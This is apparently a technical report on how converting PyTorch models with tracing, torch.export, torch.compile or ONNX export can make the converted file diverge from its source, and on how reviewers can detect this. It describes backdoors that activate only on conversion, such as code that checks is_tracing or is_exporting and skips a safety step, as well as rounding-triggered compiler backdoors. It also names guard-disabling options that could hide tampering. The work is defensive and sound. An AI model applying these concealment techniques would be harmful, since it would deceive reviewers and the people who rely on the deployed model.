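| Identical decisions | argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) | Every possible input |
| Identical tested decisions | argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) | The inputs in the test |

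Suppose the source model scores a photograph 0.7 for "stop" and 0.3 for "speed limit", and the converted model gives 0.7000001 and 0.2999999. Both models classify the photograph as "stop", even though their outputs differ slightly.

The researchers compiled three image classifiers with torch.compile, TVM and ONNX Runtime, on a CPU and on a GPU, for 18 combinations in all. For each one, they ran 100 random test images through the model before and after compilation. The output numbers changed by less than a millionth in all 18, so none of the compiled models met the standard of identical outputs. They did meet the standard of identical decisions on the tested images, since no label changed.

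No test of this kind can show that the two models make identical decisions on every input. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 values, each with 256 possible levels, so there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images of that size. If a model has a backdoor that only compilation activates, the compiled version can make the same decisions as its source on every test image but different decisions on the images the attacker cares about.

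If a model doesn't choose a single label, the reviewer needs to define what counts as the same decision. For an object detector, that might mean the same labels, in the same order, with boxes that differ by no more than a pixel. A looser definition flags fewer harmless rounding differences but misses more small divergences.

### PyTorch's trace checker, step by step

PyTorch has a built-in comparison that runs at the end of every trace unless the developer switches it off. In PyTorch 2.5, it works as follows:

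1. The tracer finishes the graph. If the option `check_trace` is on, which is the default, the checker starts.
2. The checker takes its inputs from an option called `check_inputs`. If the developer has not supplied any, it uses the example input again.
3. For each check input, PyTorch traces the source a second time. This produces a separate graph, here called the check trace.
4. PyTorch runs the original trace and the source model on the check input and compares their outputs. If these match, it also compares the original trace with the check trace. A mismatch produces a TracerWarning, but the conversion goes on.
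5. PyTorch compares the two graphs as text. Before doing so it standardises the names, replaces each call with the operations inside it, and deletes recorded shapes and labels such as `__torch_mangle_1`. It then compares the values of any tensor constants.
6. If the graphs or constants differ, PyTorch raises an error and the developer gets no converted model.

In step 4, two outputs match if

|t − s| ≤ a + r|s|

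where t is the traced model's output and s is the source model's. The number r is the option `check_tolerance`, normally 0.00001. The number a depends on the number format, and is also 0.00001 for ordinary 32-bit numbers. If the source returns 1.25, the traced model may be off by up to 0.0000225. Developers can raise the tolerance when they expect rounding differences, but a generous setting can also hide a real divergence.

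In the worked example, the source divides by the largest entry if that entry exceeds 10. A developer traces it on [1, 2], so the original trace contains only a sum.

| Check input | Source model | Original trace | Operations in the check trace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2], the default | 3 | 3 | Sum | Passes |
| [20, 5] | 1.25 | 25 | Max, divide, sum | Warning, then error |

By default, then, the checker shows only that tracing the same input twice gives the same graph, and that the graph is right for that input. It doesn't test the other branch. Adding [20, 5] to `check_inputs` reveals the problem.

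The error message shows the two graphs with plus and minus signs beside the lines that differ, followed by the first operation that differs and its source location, when it is available. The checker stops at the first input that causes an error, so a developer with several frozen branches will find them one at a time. Inputs in `check_inputs` replace the example input, so a developer who wants to check both has to list both.

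The inputs in `check_inputs` are best chosen from both sides of each condition in the source, with random ones as a supplement. Crighton and colleagues recommend filling `check_inputs` with random tensors, but PyTorch's usual random function, `torch.rand`, produces numbers between 0 and 1. In the worked example, a million such inputs would all skip the division.

### What the checker gets wrong

The default check does catch a few divergences that don't depend on the input's values. For the earlier model that calls `torch.jit.is_tracing`, the original trace and the source return different numbers, so PyTorch prints a warning. It doesn't raise an error, because the original trace and the check trace took the same path and their graphs match. The developer can therefore still save the converted model. If a model uses a number from Python's random module, the check trace will almost certainly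 contain a different number from the original trace, and the conversion fails with an error.

The checker cannot detect differences that appear only when a setting changes after conversion. If SCALE is 2 during the conversion, it is 2 in the source run and in both traces, however many check inputs there are. Batch normalisation in training mode passes the check for a similar reason.

The checker compares a single tensor, or the tensors in a tuple, and discards anything else the model returns. If a model returns its answer in a dictionary, the checker compares only the graphs. The add-or-subtract model would pass without even a warning if it returned its answer this way.

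The checker also raises false alarms. In *[jit] Shouldn't I use torch.randn_like when using torch.jit.tracing?*, a developer traced a model that draws random numbers by design. PyTorch warned that all 200 output values differed, and printed one pair as far apart as −0.38 and 5.01. They differed because the source and the trace had drawn different random numbers. Dropout in training mode causes the same warning, with a question about whether the developer forgot to call eval().

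The warning also includes instructions for switching the checker off, which is poor advice if anything else is wrong. In another thread on PyTorch's forum, the dropout warning appeared with one about sentence lengths that the tracer had frozen as constants. Someone who turned off the checker to silence the dropout warning would lose a chance to confirm the problem with sentence lengths. Calling eval() fixes the dropout problem. For models meant to be random, a developer can run a separate comparison, setting the same random seed before each run.

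The `strict` option controls only the tracer's warning about lists and its error about dictionaries, not how strict the comparison is. The YOLOv7 audit recommends setting it to True alongside the checker's own options, which is sensible because `strict=True` closes the gap described above for models that return a dictionary. But the worked example produces the same graph and passes the same default check under either setting.

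### Finding the branches in the source

To choose good check inputs, a reviewer needs to know what the source branches on. Two tools from the YOLOv7 audit can help: Semgrep, which searches code for patterns, and CodeQL, which turns a repository into a database that can be queried. Trail of Bits also has its own Semgrep rules for common PyTorch mistakes. Crighton and colleagues credit these rules with the finding about pickle files and some of their advice on code quality, but they don't credit Semgrep or CodeQL with the finding about tracing.

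A reviewer could still write rules for this purpose. Useful things to search for in the model's code include:

- an `if`, `while` or `for` whose condition or range depends on an input;
- `.item()`, `.tolist()`, `.numpy()`, `float()` and `int()`, which turn tensors into ordinary Python values;
- `self.training`, global variables and calls to Python's random module;
- `is_tracing`, `is_scripting` and the internal functions that do the same job.

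The search will produce many harmless results, because Python doesn't require type declarations and a pattern-matching tool often can't determine whether the condition in `if flag:` is a tensor or a setting. It can also miss a branch inside a library that the model imports. Even with both tools, the auditors did not have time to examine every component of YOLOv7 in detail.

Tracer warnings have different strengths. They appear when a tensor really does become a Python value, so they don't depend on guessing types. However, the tracer can only warn about code that runs. Suppose one branch is nested inside another:

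```
if x.max() > 10:
    x = x / x.max()
    if x.min() < 0:
        x = x.abs()
```

A text search finds both conditions, but a trace on [1, 2] produces a warning only about the outer one, because Python never reaches the inner one.

Once the reviewer has a list of branches, they can trace the source along each path and compare the graphs. Twenty independent branches allow more than a million combinations, but 21 traces are enough to see what each branch does by itself. The first trace is a baseline, and each of the other 20 changes one branch from that baseline.

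A reviewer can compare the branches of a condition without finding an input that triggers each one, which may be hard, especially if an attacker wrote the condition. In a scratch copy of the source, they can replace the condition with True, trace the model, then replace it with False and trace it again. For the traffic-sign classifier, only one of the two graphs would contain the operations that grey out yellow patches. The reviewer can then look for those operations in the supplier's file, and would find that this safety check is missing.

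Comparing traces with each other does not help detect code that checks whether a trace is under way, because that code takes the same path in every trace. To detect it, the reviewer has to compare a trace with an ordinary run.

### Running both models on many inputs

PyTorch's checker examines a trace when someone creates it. Someone who receives the finished file needs to test it differently, by loading both the file and the source model with its weights and giving them the same inputs.

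The models must be as repeatable as possible, or random differences will hide real ones. For CUDA graphs, which record a series of GPU operations and replay them, NVIDIA's *Debugging Strategies* advises developers to fix the random seed, turn on PyTorch's deterministic algorithms and put the model in evaluation mode. Its example code also gives each version a fresh copy of the input. This is wise with any model, because an in-place operation in the first run could otherwise change the second run's input. Before comparing the models, a reviewer can also run the source twice on the same input. If the two outputs differ, comparing the source with the converted model is meaningless.

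The outputs of the converted model and its source need comparing one by one, because accuracy scores alone can miss differences. Two models can each label 9,000 of 10,000 images correctly and still disagree on 2,000 of them, if they make their mistakes on different images. A difference in accuracy is still a useful sign that something is wrong. *ML-EXray* (2021) found that converting image classifiers for mobile phones could lower their accuracy by 1 to 2 per cent even when the weights kept their full 32-bit precision. In one case, a version of MobileNetV3 scored 0 per cent because it gave invalid or constant output.

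The test inputs should include ordinary images, images with different sizes and ranges of values, batches of different sizes, and some malformed inputs. If the source model raises an error and the converted model returns a label, that is a divergence, and tracing may have dropped an input check. The comparison should also be part of the project's automatic tests, so that it runs whenever someone changes the code. YOLOv7 had no such tests when Crighton and colleagues audited it.

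Suppose the two models agree on every input in a large test. Let p be the proportion of inputs on which they would disagree, and let the test consist of n inputs drawn independently from the same source. The probability of seeing no disagreement is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the two models disagree on a fraction p of inputs, the probability of finding no mismatches in n randomly chosen inputs is (1 − p)^n. If a test finds no mismatches and this probability is below 5 per cent for some value of p, the true fraction is probably smaller. Setting the probability to 5 per cent gives a limit for p of approximately 3/n. After testing 10,000 inputs without a mismatch, a reviewer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the models disagree on no more than about 0.03 per cent of similar inputs.

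That is reassuring about ordinary use, but it is almost no evidence about whether the model has a backdoor. If a trigger appears by chance in one input in a billion, the probability that at least one of the n test inputs contains it is about n divided by a billion.

| Inputs tested, all matching | Highest plausible mismatch rate | Chance of having met the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1 in 10 million |
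| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 95% |

At a thousand images a second, running the tests in the last row would take five weeks. Many triggers are far rarer than one in a billion inputs, and an attacker supplies one deliberately. The calculation also assumes that the test inputs resemble those the model will receive in use.

A search can sometimes find differences between the two models better than random sampling. The reviewer starts with an ordinary input and adjusts it a little at a time, keeping changes that push the models' outputs further apart. This works well for differences that grow gradually, such as rounding, but badly for frozen branches. In the worked example, the source and the file traced on [1, 2] agree exactly until the largest entry passes 10, so small adjustments to an ordinary input leave the difference at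 zero and the reviewer can't tell which ones to keep.

A reviewer can also test a property that the model ought to have. This is called metamorphic testing, and it doesn't require running the source model. In the worked example, doubling an input whose largest entry is already above 10 should leave the answer unchanged, because the model divides by that entry. The source returns 1.25 for both [20, 5] and [40, 10]. The file traced on [1, 2] returns 25 and then 50, so it must be wrong. The reviewer has to know which properties should hold. For a traffic-sign classifier, one might be that a small sticker in the corner of a stop sign never changes the label. Testing this would catch the yellow square only if the test used a sticker close enough to it in colour and position.

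### Testing the converter instead of the model

The methods so far each examine a single model. Researchers also test conversion tools in general, mainly by fuzzing, which means giving a program many automatically generated inputs, in this case whole models.

*NeuRI* (2023) describes a typical way for a fuzzer to recognise a wrong result. The fuzzer runs each generated model directly and after compilation, and reports a bug if the results differ by more than a small rounding error. It also reports crashes during compilation, but it doesn't count errors in the direct run as bugs, because the generated model itself may be invalid. That is reasonable for a fuzzer, but a reviewer with a real model should not ignore these errors. If the source raises an error and the converted model does not, conversion may have removed a safety check.

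*NNSmith* (2022) generates varied but valid models, exports them from PyTorch to ONNX and runs them through several compilers. It found 72 bugs. Most were crashes, which a developer would notice, but 17 made the compiled model return different results from PyTorch. Some of the faults came from simplifying a calculation incorrectly. *NNSmith* also found 10 bugs in PyTorch's exporter, so an error can enter before the compiler receives the model. Two earlier fuzzers, LEMON and GraphFuzzer, could not have triggered 49 of the 72 bugs.

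Which compiler bugs turn up depends on the kind of model used for testing. *A Tale of Two DL Cities* (2024) presents OPERA, which reuses tests that developers wrote for libraries such as PyTorch to test compilers. Each test is a model with a single operation. In the same testing time, OPERA found 79 bugs in TVM, 43 in Nvidia's TensorRT and 48 in Intel's OpenVINO, while *NNSmith* found 11, 2 and 5. Of the 90 bugs that developers confirmed or fixed, 87 were in the stage that reads a model and translates it into the compiler's own form. Single-operation models are good at exposing mistakes in that stage, but most optimisation errors need a more complicated model to expose them.

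*Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) presents OATest, a tool for testing compiler optimisations. It found 56 previously unknown bugs, 40 in TVM and 16 in ONNX Runtime. Developers confirmed 42 of them, 33 of which were optimisation errors. Five of the 33 appeared only when several optimisations interacted, so testing each optimisation separately would have missed them.

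Researchers have also tried metamorphic testing on compilers. According to Chen and colleagues, the tool MT-DLComp used it to reveal small numerical changes caused by compilation, but its developers did not consider what these might mean for security.

The number of bugs is a good reason to keep a conversion tool up to date and not to assume that it is correct, but it is little evidence about tracing. A tracer that freezes a branch is behaving as documented, so this will not be fixed. A fuzzer whose models are lists of tensor operations also cannot test for it, because those models contain no Python branches. Even if testing finds no bugs in the tool, a supplier may have used it dishonestly.

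### Locating the operation where outputs part

A large model performs thousands of operations, so when a converted model gives a different output from its source, the output alone doesn't show which operations caused the difference.

PyTorch (2026) announced DebugMode, an improved tool for this comparison, with version 2.10. As a model runs, DebugMode logs each operation with a hash of its result. The developer runs both versions of the model on the same input and compares the logs. The hashes should match line by line, and the operation at the first mismatch is usually the one at fault.

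In *DebugMode*, Pawakapan and Yu demonstrate this with a small function that adds the ReLU of x to the cosine of x. They deliberately give the compiler a faulty rule that replaces cosine with sine.

| Operation in the source | Hash in the normal run | Hash in the compiled run |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4.574 | 4.574 |
| Cosine | 6.218 | 5.761 |
| Addition | 10.792 | 10.335 |

The difference in the final results starts one line before the addition, where the compiled run's log also lists sine instead of cosine.

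These hashes are much weaker than the ones used in digital signatures. By default, DebugMode adds up the absolute values of a tensor's entries. Similar tensors get similar hashes, so a reader can tell a rounding difference from a large error. But [1, 2], [2, 1] and [−1, −2] all have the hash 3. An operation that reversed every sign would leave the hash unchanged, although it would normally have its own line in the log. Pawakapan and Yu also describe an alternative hash, but it returns 0 for any tensor whose entries are all equal.

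DebugMode is still a prototype, and the tutorial covers only eager mode and torch.compile. A reviewer with a TorchScript file can still run the source model under DebugMode and compare the log with the file's inlined graph. If the source subtracts 1 in an ordinary run and adds 1 during tracing, the log will contain `aten::sub` where the graph contains `aten::add`. The two lists won't match exactly, because DebugMode logs some layers as several smaller operations, such as a linear layer as a transposition followed by a multiplication and addition.

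The reviewer can also compare components one at a time. In the version of the worked example with a separate Scale component, suppose the file was traced on [20, 5]. Given [1, 2], Scale returns [1, 2] in the source and [0.5, 1] in the file, so the divergence must be inside Scale and not in the sum that follows. For bigger models, NVIDIA suggests saving important tensors from both versions and comparing their largest, smallest and average values. *ML-EXray* automated a similar comparison for phones by logging every layer of the deployed model and a reference version.

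All of this requires an input for which the source and converted models already give different answers. DebugMode will not find a trigger, but it could show what a trigger does once somebody has one.

### Running a backdoor detector on the converted file

Backdoor detectors check a single model for signs that it responds to a trigger, rather than comparing two models. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small pattern that pushes images of every kind towards the same label. STRIP blends an input with other images and flags the input if the label doesn't change.

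A backdoor detector may give different results on the source and the traced file. In the traffic-sign example, the greying-out step can hide the trigger from a detector that runs the source. The traced file has an ordinary backdoor in its weights, of the kind these detectors were designed to find. A reviewer should therefore run the detector on the file that will be deployed and, if possible, on the source as well, because a large difference between the two results would be a reason to investigate.

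Some detectors need gradients, which measure how the output would respond to small changes in each input value. A traced model can usually supply them because, according to PyTorch's guide, tracing copies the parameters in a way that still allows gradients. But Chen and colleagues point out that compiled executables typically lack the code for computing gradients, so only detectors that work from outputs alone can examine them directly.

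A clean result from a backdoor detector is limited evidence, even when the detector is run on the right file. It can miss a trigger unlike those it was designed to find, and it doesn't test for differences from the source that aren't backdoors, such as a missing check for malformed images.

### Proving that two versions are equivalent

Translation validation tries to show that two versions of a model match on every input, which sampling can't do. A tool expresses the model before and after conversion as logical formulas, then uses a program called an SMT solver to check whether the two results differ for any input. The solver can produce such an input if one exists, and if it proves that none exists, the versions are equivalent.

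For the worked example, the question would be whether any x makes

sum(x) ≠ sum(x / max(x)), with max(x) > 10

The solver might return [20, 5]. It would find such an input just as readily if the condition were true for only one image in a billion, because it works from the condition itself instead of testing samples.

Scale and rounding make it difficult to compare a compiled model with its source. Chen and colleagues discuss a validator for MLIR, a toolkit for building compilers, but it supports only a limited set of well-known transformations and mainly looks for logical errors. A compiler may also rearrange a calculation in a way that is correct for exact numbers but changes the last digit on a real computer. A validator that requires identical outputs would reject nearly every compiled model, while one that assumes exact arithmetic would miss any backdoor that depends on rounding. The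 researchers conclude that existing tools can't be applied directly to their attack, and leave the necessary methods to future work.

Some forms of proof are less ambitious. Tools such as ReluDiff and NeuroDiff attempt differential verification, in which they try to prove a limit on how far the outputs of two similar networks can differ across a range of inputs. *ProCerDCL* (2026) tries to verify compiler optimisations probabilistically, treating the compiler as a black box. But a probabilistic guarantee depends on how the inputs are distributed, so, like the sampling calculation, it is weak when an attacker picks the input.

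For a traced PyTorch model today, the practical approach is to combine the other methods. The table compares how they handle the main causes of divergence. It leaves out DebugMode because that tool is for explaining a difference someone has already found.

| Method | Frozen branch or number | Different setting or mode | Code that checks for tracing | Converter or compiler bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
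| Searching the source | Lists places to check | Lists places to check | Finds known function names | No |
| Tracer warnings | Often, on the path taken | No | No | No |
| Default trace check | No | Warns about dropout | If the example shows it | If the example shows it |
| Trace check with chosen inputs | If an input takes the other path | Warns about dropout | If an input shows it | If an input shows it |
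| Comparing graphs from varied traces | If the traces cover both paths | If the traces vary the setting | No | No |
| Running both models | If an input shows it | If the source has the intended setting | If an input shows it | If an input shows it |
| Fuzzing the converter | No | No | No | Many, but not all |
| Detector on the converted file | Backdoors only | Backdoors only | Backdoors only | Backdoors only |
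| Translation validation | In principle | In principle | In principle | Logical errors in supported steps |

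## Do torch.export and torch.compile remove the problem?

PyTorch's newer conversion tools, torch.export and torch.compile, do not silently drop one side of a data-dependent branch, which is the best-known fault of tracing. When torch.export reaches such a branch, it stops with an error, and torch.compile goes back to ordinary Python to decide which side to run. A converted model can still differ from its source for other reasons, and upgrading PyTorch does not fix already traced files.

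### The end of TorchScript

PyTorch formally deprecated TorchScript in version 2.10, released in January 2026, although PyTorch (2025) had already labelled it deprecated in a manual page the summer before. Deprecated features usually still work, but torch.jit, the part of the library that contains tracing and scripting, may fail on Python 3.14, according to the 2.10 release notes. In the same notes, PyTorch tells developers to use torch.compile or torch.export instead. For devices that run TorchScript files without Python, PyTorch (2026) names ExecuTorch as the replacement.

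PyTorch 2.14, released on 2 September 2026, made TorchScript's deprecation warnings visible, which suggests that many users hadn't been seeing them (PyTorch, 2026). The announcements for 2.10, 2.11, 2.12 and 2.14 give no date for removing TorchScript. PyTorch plans a release every two months, so anyone who depends on the format has reason to keep checking the announcements.

TorchScript took a long time to deprecate, partly because of hardware companies. According to a reply in the forum thread *The nuances of PyTorch Graph Capture*, many vendors were still connecting their products to PyTorch through TorchScript, and torch.export wasn't ready. PyTorch's announcements don't include figures on how many models or products still use the TorchScript format.

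A newer version of PyTorch cannot restore a branch that tracing dropped, because the branch isn't in the file. Restoring it requires converting the model again from the source code and weights, perhaps with some rewriting. A company that has lost the repository, or whose hardware accepts only TorchScript, may well keep the old file and an old version of PyTorch to run it. That version may lack security fixes, such as the 2.6.0 fix for the weights_only setting.

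### The branch under torch.export

PyTorch's *torch.export Programming Model* (2024) explains that, to record a graph, torch.export replaces the tensors in the example input with fake tensors, which have a shape and a data type but no values. An operation on fake tensors computes only the shape and data type of its result.

A fake tensor, like a placeholder in symbolic tracing, has no value to compare with 10, so exporting the worked example fails with an error whether the example input is [1, 2] or [20, 5].

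Wen, Chen and colleagues, in *torch.export Tutorial*, reproduce the error for a similar branch. The message gives the line of source code and suggests torch.cond, an operation that takes a condition and two functions. With torch.cond, the worked example becomes:

```
def forward(self, x):
    x = torch.cond(
        x.max() > 10,
        lambda x: x / x.max(),
        lambda x: x.clone(),
        (x,),
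    )
    return x.sum()
```

The clone() call returns a copy of x. The exported graph is, in essence:

```
m    = max(x)
test = m > 10
y    = cond(test, divide_side, copy_side, x)
out  = sum(y)
```

The file stores each side as its own small graph, so the exported model returns 3 for [1, 2] and 1.25 for [20, 5], as the source does. A reviewer can also read both sides in the file. If the traffic-sign classifier used torch.cond for its greying-out step, that step would appear in the exported graph whichever example image the developer used.

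The operation requires, among other things, that both branches return tensors of the same shape and type and that neither branch alters its input. PyTorch 2.14 added torch.switch, which chooses among more than two branches.

A developer can also get rid of the error without torch.cond, by deleting the branch or making the decision outside the model. PyTorch's *Common Graph Breaks* (2025) recommends making the decision outside the model for torch.compile if the condition doesn't really depend on the input. The developer computes the condition once, stores True or False, and branches on the stored value. If the condition does depend on the input, the converted model has a frozen branch again, this time without a tracer warning. Developers may make such changes in a private copy of the code, so a reviewer should ask for the exact source used for the export and compare it with the repository.

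torch.export can evaluate a branch condition that depends on a tensor's size, because fake tensors do have sizes. An older version of PyTorch's documentation includes a function that adds 1 to a tensor with more than five rows and subtracts 1 from any other. When the function is exported with a ten-row example, the graph contains only the addition. A traced graph would lose the subtraction too, but the exported model by default accepts only ten-row inputs and raises an error for any other number of rows.

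A developer can declare that the number of rows may vary. PyTorch then records the condition "more than five rows" and checks it against the declared range during export. A range starting at six passes, but one starting at two causes an error. In version 2.14, developers can also declare sizes with the experimental `@dynamic_spec` feature. It hides the example's size from the exporter, so a branch like this one normally stops the export.

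### The branch under torch.compile

PyTorch calls it a graph break when torch.compile hands code it can't trace to ordinary Python. For the worked example, this gives three stages:

1. The first graph works out whether the largest entry exceeds 10.
2. Python reads the answer and takes one side of the branch.
3. Another graph does the rest, which is either the division and the sum or the sum alone.

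If the first input is [1, 2], PyTorch compiles a graph for the sum alone. When [20, 5] arrives later, Python takes the other branch and PyTorch compiles a second graph for that branch. Both results match the source code. The model runs more slowly, though, because execution has to return to Python partway through.

### What guards check

Each of these graphs has its own guards, which are conditions on things such as tensor sizes and settings. PyTorch checks these guards on every call before using the graph.

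*Inside torch.compile Guards* (Jain, 2025) shows the guards for a small model that normalises its input and then adds two numbers, 2 and 5, from a global object. The graph contains 2 and 5 as constants, as a traced graph would, but one guard checks that the first number is still 2 and another checks that the second is still 5. Other guards check that the input has four rows and eight columns and that the normalisation layer's settings are unchanged.

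Jain then calls the model with eight rows. The size guard fails, and PyTorch logs an expected size of 4 and an actual size of 8. In general, PyTorch goes through the graphs it has already compiled for the function and uses the first one whose guards all hold. If there isn't one, it compiles another. By default, it stops recompiling after eight recompilations and runs any new cases in eager mode, but it still uses the existing graphs when their guards hold.

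torch.compile avoids the earlier problem with the global SCALE. Changing SCALE from 2 to 3 makes a guard fail, and torch.compile then compiles a new graph that multiplies by 3.

Checking guards takes time, and the GPU may sit idle while the CPU does it. Jain measured about 0.9 milliseconds of checking per call for a model with many nested layers, which matters if the model itself takes only a few milliseconds. PyTorch therefore lets developers drop some guards. Dropping those on built-in layers cut the time to about 0.37 milliseconds, and dropping those on all layers cut it almost to zero.

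These options are unsafe, as their names indicate. PyTorch's *Reducing Guard Overhead* (2026) warns that if the guarded state changes, torch.compile "may silently run a stale compiled artifact and produce incorrect results". With `skip_guard_on_globals_unsafe`, for example, the model would keep multiplying by the old SCALE. The most drastic option "will drop all the safety guarantees", according to PyTorch's *torch.compiler.skip_all_guards_unsafe*.

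A developer can use `guard_filter_fn` to choose which guards to drop at compile time, and Jain recommends this for people who control the compilation but not the machine that runs the model. The operator of that machine might see nothing unusual in the serving code. A reviewer should search the compilation script for `guard_filter_fn` and the serving code for `skip_guard_eval_unsafe`, which drops most guards after a warm-up period.

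### How far does "sound" go?

PyTorch's manual calls torch.export "sound" in comparison with torch.jit.trace, on the fairly narrow grounds that torch.export can follow calculations on sizes and records the conditions under which the graph is valid for other inputs. The older edition said more explicitly that these conditions concern "the shapes (not values) of input tensors". This is an improvement on tracing, but an exported model can satisfy every size condition and still behave differently from its source.

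torch.export turns plain Python values into constants. PyTorch's programming guide gives the example of a function that returns x + (y + 7), exported with the plain number 3 as y. The exported graph adds 10 to x in place of y + 7. Because y is an input, calling the exported model with a different y causes an error. A global setting such as SCALE and the flag for training or evaluation mode are not inputs, so their values at export become constants that nothing checks.

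More values can become constants in PyTorch's non-strict mode, which runs the source in the normal Python interpreter with fake tensors, than in strict mode, which analyses the code without running it. Wen and colleagues test both on a function that adds id(x), Python's identifying number for the object x, to a tensor. Strict mode stops with an error, while non-strict mode writes the constant 140360892687888 into the graph. A number from Python's random module would presumably become a constant in the same way.

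PyTorch's 2.10 release notes refer to non-strict mode as the default for torch.export. The older manual warned that this mode could make the exported model diverge from the original, but the programming guide recommends it on the grounds that conditions on shapes are enough for most models. Even if so, a reviewer cares about the exceptions and should find out which mode the supplier used.

Since version 2.9, PyTorch has put the extra checks on an exported model's inputs into a separate function. According to the release notes, users can delete the call to this function or leave it out by passing `check_guards=False`. Without the checks, a model exported for six or more rows could accept three rows and add 1 where the source would subtract 1.

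Developers can define their own tensor operations, called custom operators. The programming guide's example wraps NumPy's sine function. Tracing would store NumPy's result for the example input, but torch.export records a call to the operator, so NumPy runs on every new input. But the graph shows only the operator's name, and the operator's code could contain a branch or a test for a trigger. A reviewer also has to read that code, in the version installed on the deployed machine.

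A badly written custom operator can also cause divergence by accident. PyTorch doesn't allow a custom operator to return a tensor that shares memory with one of its inputs. According to the 2.9 notes, some operators that break this rule used to give correct results under torch.compile and may now silently give wrong ones. PyTorch's `torch.library.opcheck` tests for this mistake.

After exporting a model, developers often rewrite its graph in terms of simpler operations, using a table of replacement rules. The manual's example of a custom rule replaces a convolution, the main operation in many image models, with one that returns twice the result. The example is only meant to show how the feature works, but it changes the model's calculations after the export. An accurate export therefore doesn't guarantee that the final file matches the source code.

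A developer can mark a function with `assume_constant_result` to tell the compiler that the function always returns the same value. According to a comment in Android's copy of the PyTorch source, torch.compile doesn't check this. If the function reads SCALE, a later change to SCALE may have no effect.

With the newer tools, a model's code can still check whether it is being converted, as it can with torch.jit.is_tracing. PyTorch's *torch.compiler.is_compiling* describes a function that indicates whether torch.compile or torch.export is processing the model. The function described in *torch.compiler.is_exporting* returns True only for torch.export, so a model could behave the same in eager mode and under torch.compile but differently in the exported file.

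Both manual pages describe using these functions to skip logic that the converted model doesn't need. Printing and logging are common examples. The traffic-sign classifier's author could use them to skip the greying-out step, with the ready excuse that the step contains a data-dependent branch, which torch.export rejects. An honest developer in a hurry might skip the step for the same reason. Both function names belong on the list of things to search for in the source.

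The table compares how the three tools handle the main cases, assuming that nobody has switched off any guards.

| In the source | torch.jit.trace | torch.export | torch.compile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch on a tensor's values | Keeps the example's path, with a warning | Error, unless rewritten | Python decides on each call |
| Branch on a tensor's size | Keeps the example's path, with a warning | Keeps one path and rejects sizes that need the other | Uses or compiles a graph that fits the size |
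| Global setting | Constant | Constant | Constant with a guard |
| Training or evaluation mode | Fixed at conversion | Fixed at conversion | Fixed, with a guard |
| Check for conversion | Path meant for conversion | Path meant for conversion | Path meant for conversion |

### The change in ONNX export

Until version 2.9, PyTorch's function for making ONNX files, torch.onnx.export, relied on TorchScript by default, so some people used TorchScript without choosing it. Even a developer who chose the newer exporter could end up with a traced model. In an example on sdpython, a site with recipes for exporting models, torch.export rejects a model with a data-dependent branch. With the newer exporter switched on, torch.onnx.export traces the model instead and still produces a file, but according to the recipe the result is "not exactly the same as the initial model".

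| PyTorch version | Default method for ONNX export | Result for the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 and earlier | TorchScript | A file with one path |
| 2.9 | torch.export, with the old exporter as a fallback | Possibly a file with one path |
| 2.10 and later | torch.export only | An error, unless rewritten |

According to the 2.9 release notes, the new default may reveal errors that the old exporter masked. Developers can still use the old method by setting `dynamo=False`, although PyTorch advises fixing the cause. If an export starts failing after an upgrade, the ONNX files that the same script produced earlier are worth rechecking, because they may be missing a branch.

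### Was the advice to YOLOv7 right?

Crighton and colleagues advised YOLOv7's maintainers to replace tracing and scripting with torch.compile in the long term. This is good advice for preventing lost branches, because Python would still evaluate the conditions that depend on the input, and guards would catch changes in image size or settings. Users would also run the project's own source code, so reviewers could learn more about the deployed model by reading the source than they can when the model is a traced file.

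The advice suits only some users, because torch.compile normally runs on a machine that has Python and the source code. Someone who needs a file for a phone would have to use torch.export and rewrite any branch that depends on the image.

Nor does torch.compile remove numerical differences. PyTorch (2026) describes one in addcdiv, an operation that many training methods use to update a model's weights:

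result = input + value × (tensor1 / tensor2)

The compiled version did the multiplication and division as separate steps and rounded slightly differently from eager mode. The differences built up over thousands of training steps. The fix uses an instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding, and compiled results for this operation now match eager mode on Nvidia GPUs to the last bit. PyTorch has since extended the fix to Intel GPUs.

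That fixes one operation out of many. Since version 2.10, PyTorch's deterministic setting has also applied to torch.compile, ensuring that two compilations of a model perform exactly the same operations. This makes compiled results repeatable, but they can still differ from those of eager mode. An input may also run through a compiled graph on one server and in eager mode on another that has already reached the recompilation limit, so the two servers could return slightly different numbers.

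A change in the last digit of a score hardly ever matters for an object detector, but Chen and colleagues built backdoors that are activated by this kind of rounding. One of the compilers they used was torch.compile.

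## Can a compiler create a backdoor through rounding alone?

A compiler with no malicious code can activate a backdoor through rounding, but all the convincing demonstrations start with weights that an attacker has prepared. Chen and colleagues, who built such backdoors, also looked for the effect in 100 popular models that nobody had tampered with. They report finding it in 31, although that result is weaker than it sounds.

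### Why honest compilers change a model's numbers

Most of the models in these experiments use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. The format can't represent every number exactly, so the computer stores the nearest one available and rounds again after each calculation. As a result, the order of an addition can affect the answer:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

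(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Near 100 million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so in the first line the computer rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000.

Compilers rearrange calculations to make models faster, for instance by fusing operations. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the source model calculates

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0

TVM works out the constants in advance and produces 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic. With x = 10 and 32-bit rounding after every step, they differ by about a ten-millionth:

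| Step | Source model | Compiled model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply x by 0.1 | 1.00000000 | 1.00000000 |
| Add 0.3 (source) or 0.2 (compiled) | 1.29999995 | 1.20000005 |
| Subtract 0.1 | 1.19999993 | No such step |
| Divide by √1.0 | 1.19999993 | No such step |

Dividing work between processors also changes the order of additions. One processor core can add up a long list from start to finish, while two cores would each add up half and then combine the totals. GPUs split the work into many more pieces, and different chips split it differently. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* with a 100 by 100 grid of numbers, all equal to 0.01. The squares of these numbers should add up to exactly 1. The same code returned 0.99999994 on an Nvidia A100 and 0.99999905 on the newer H100.

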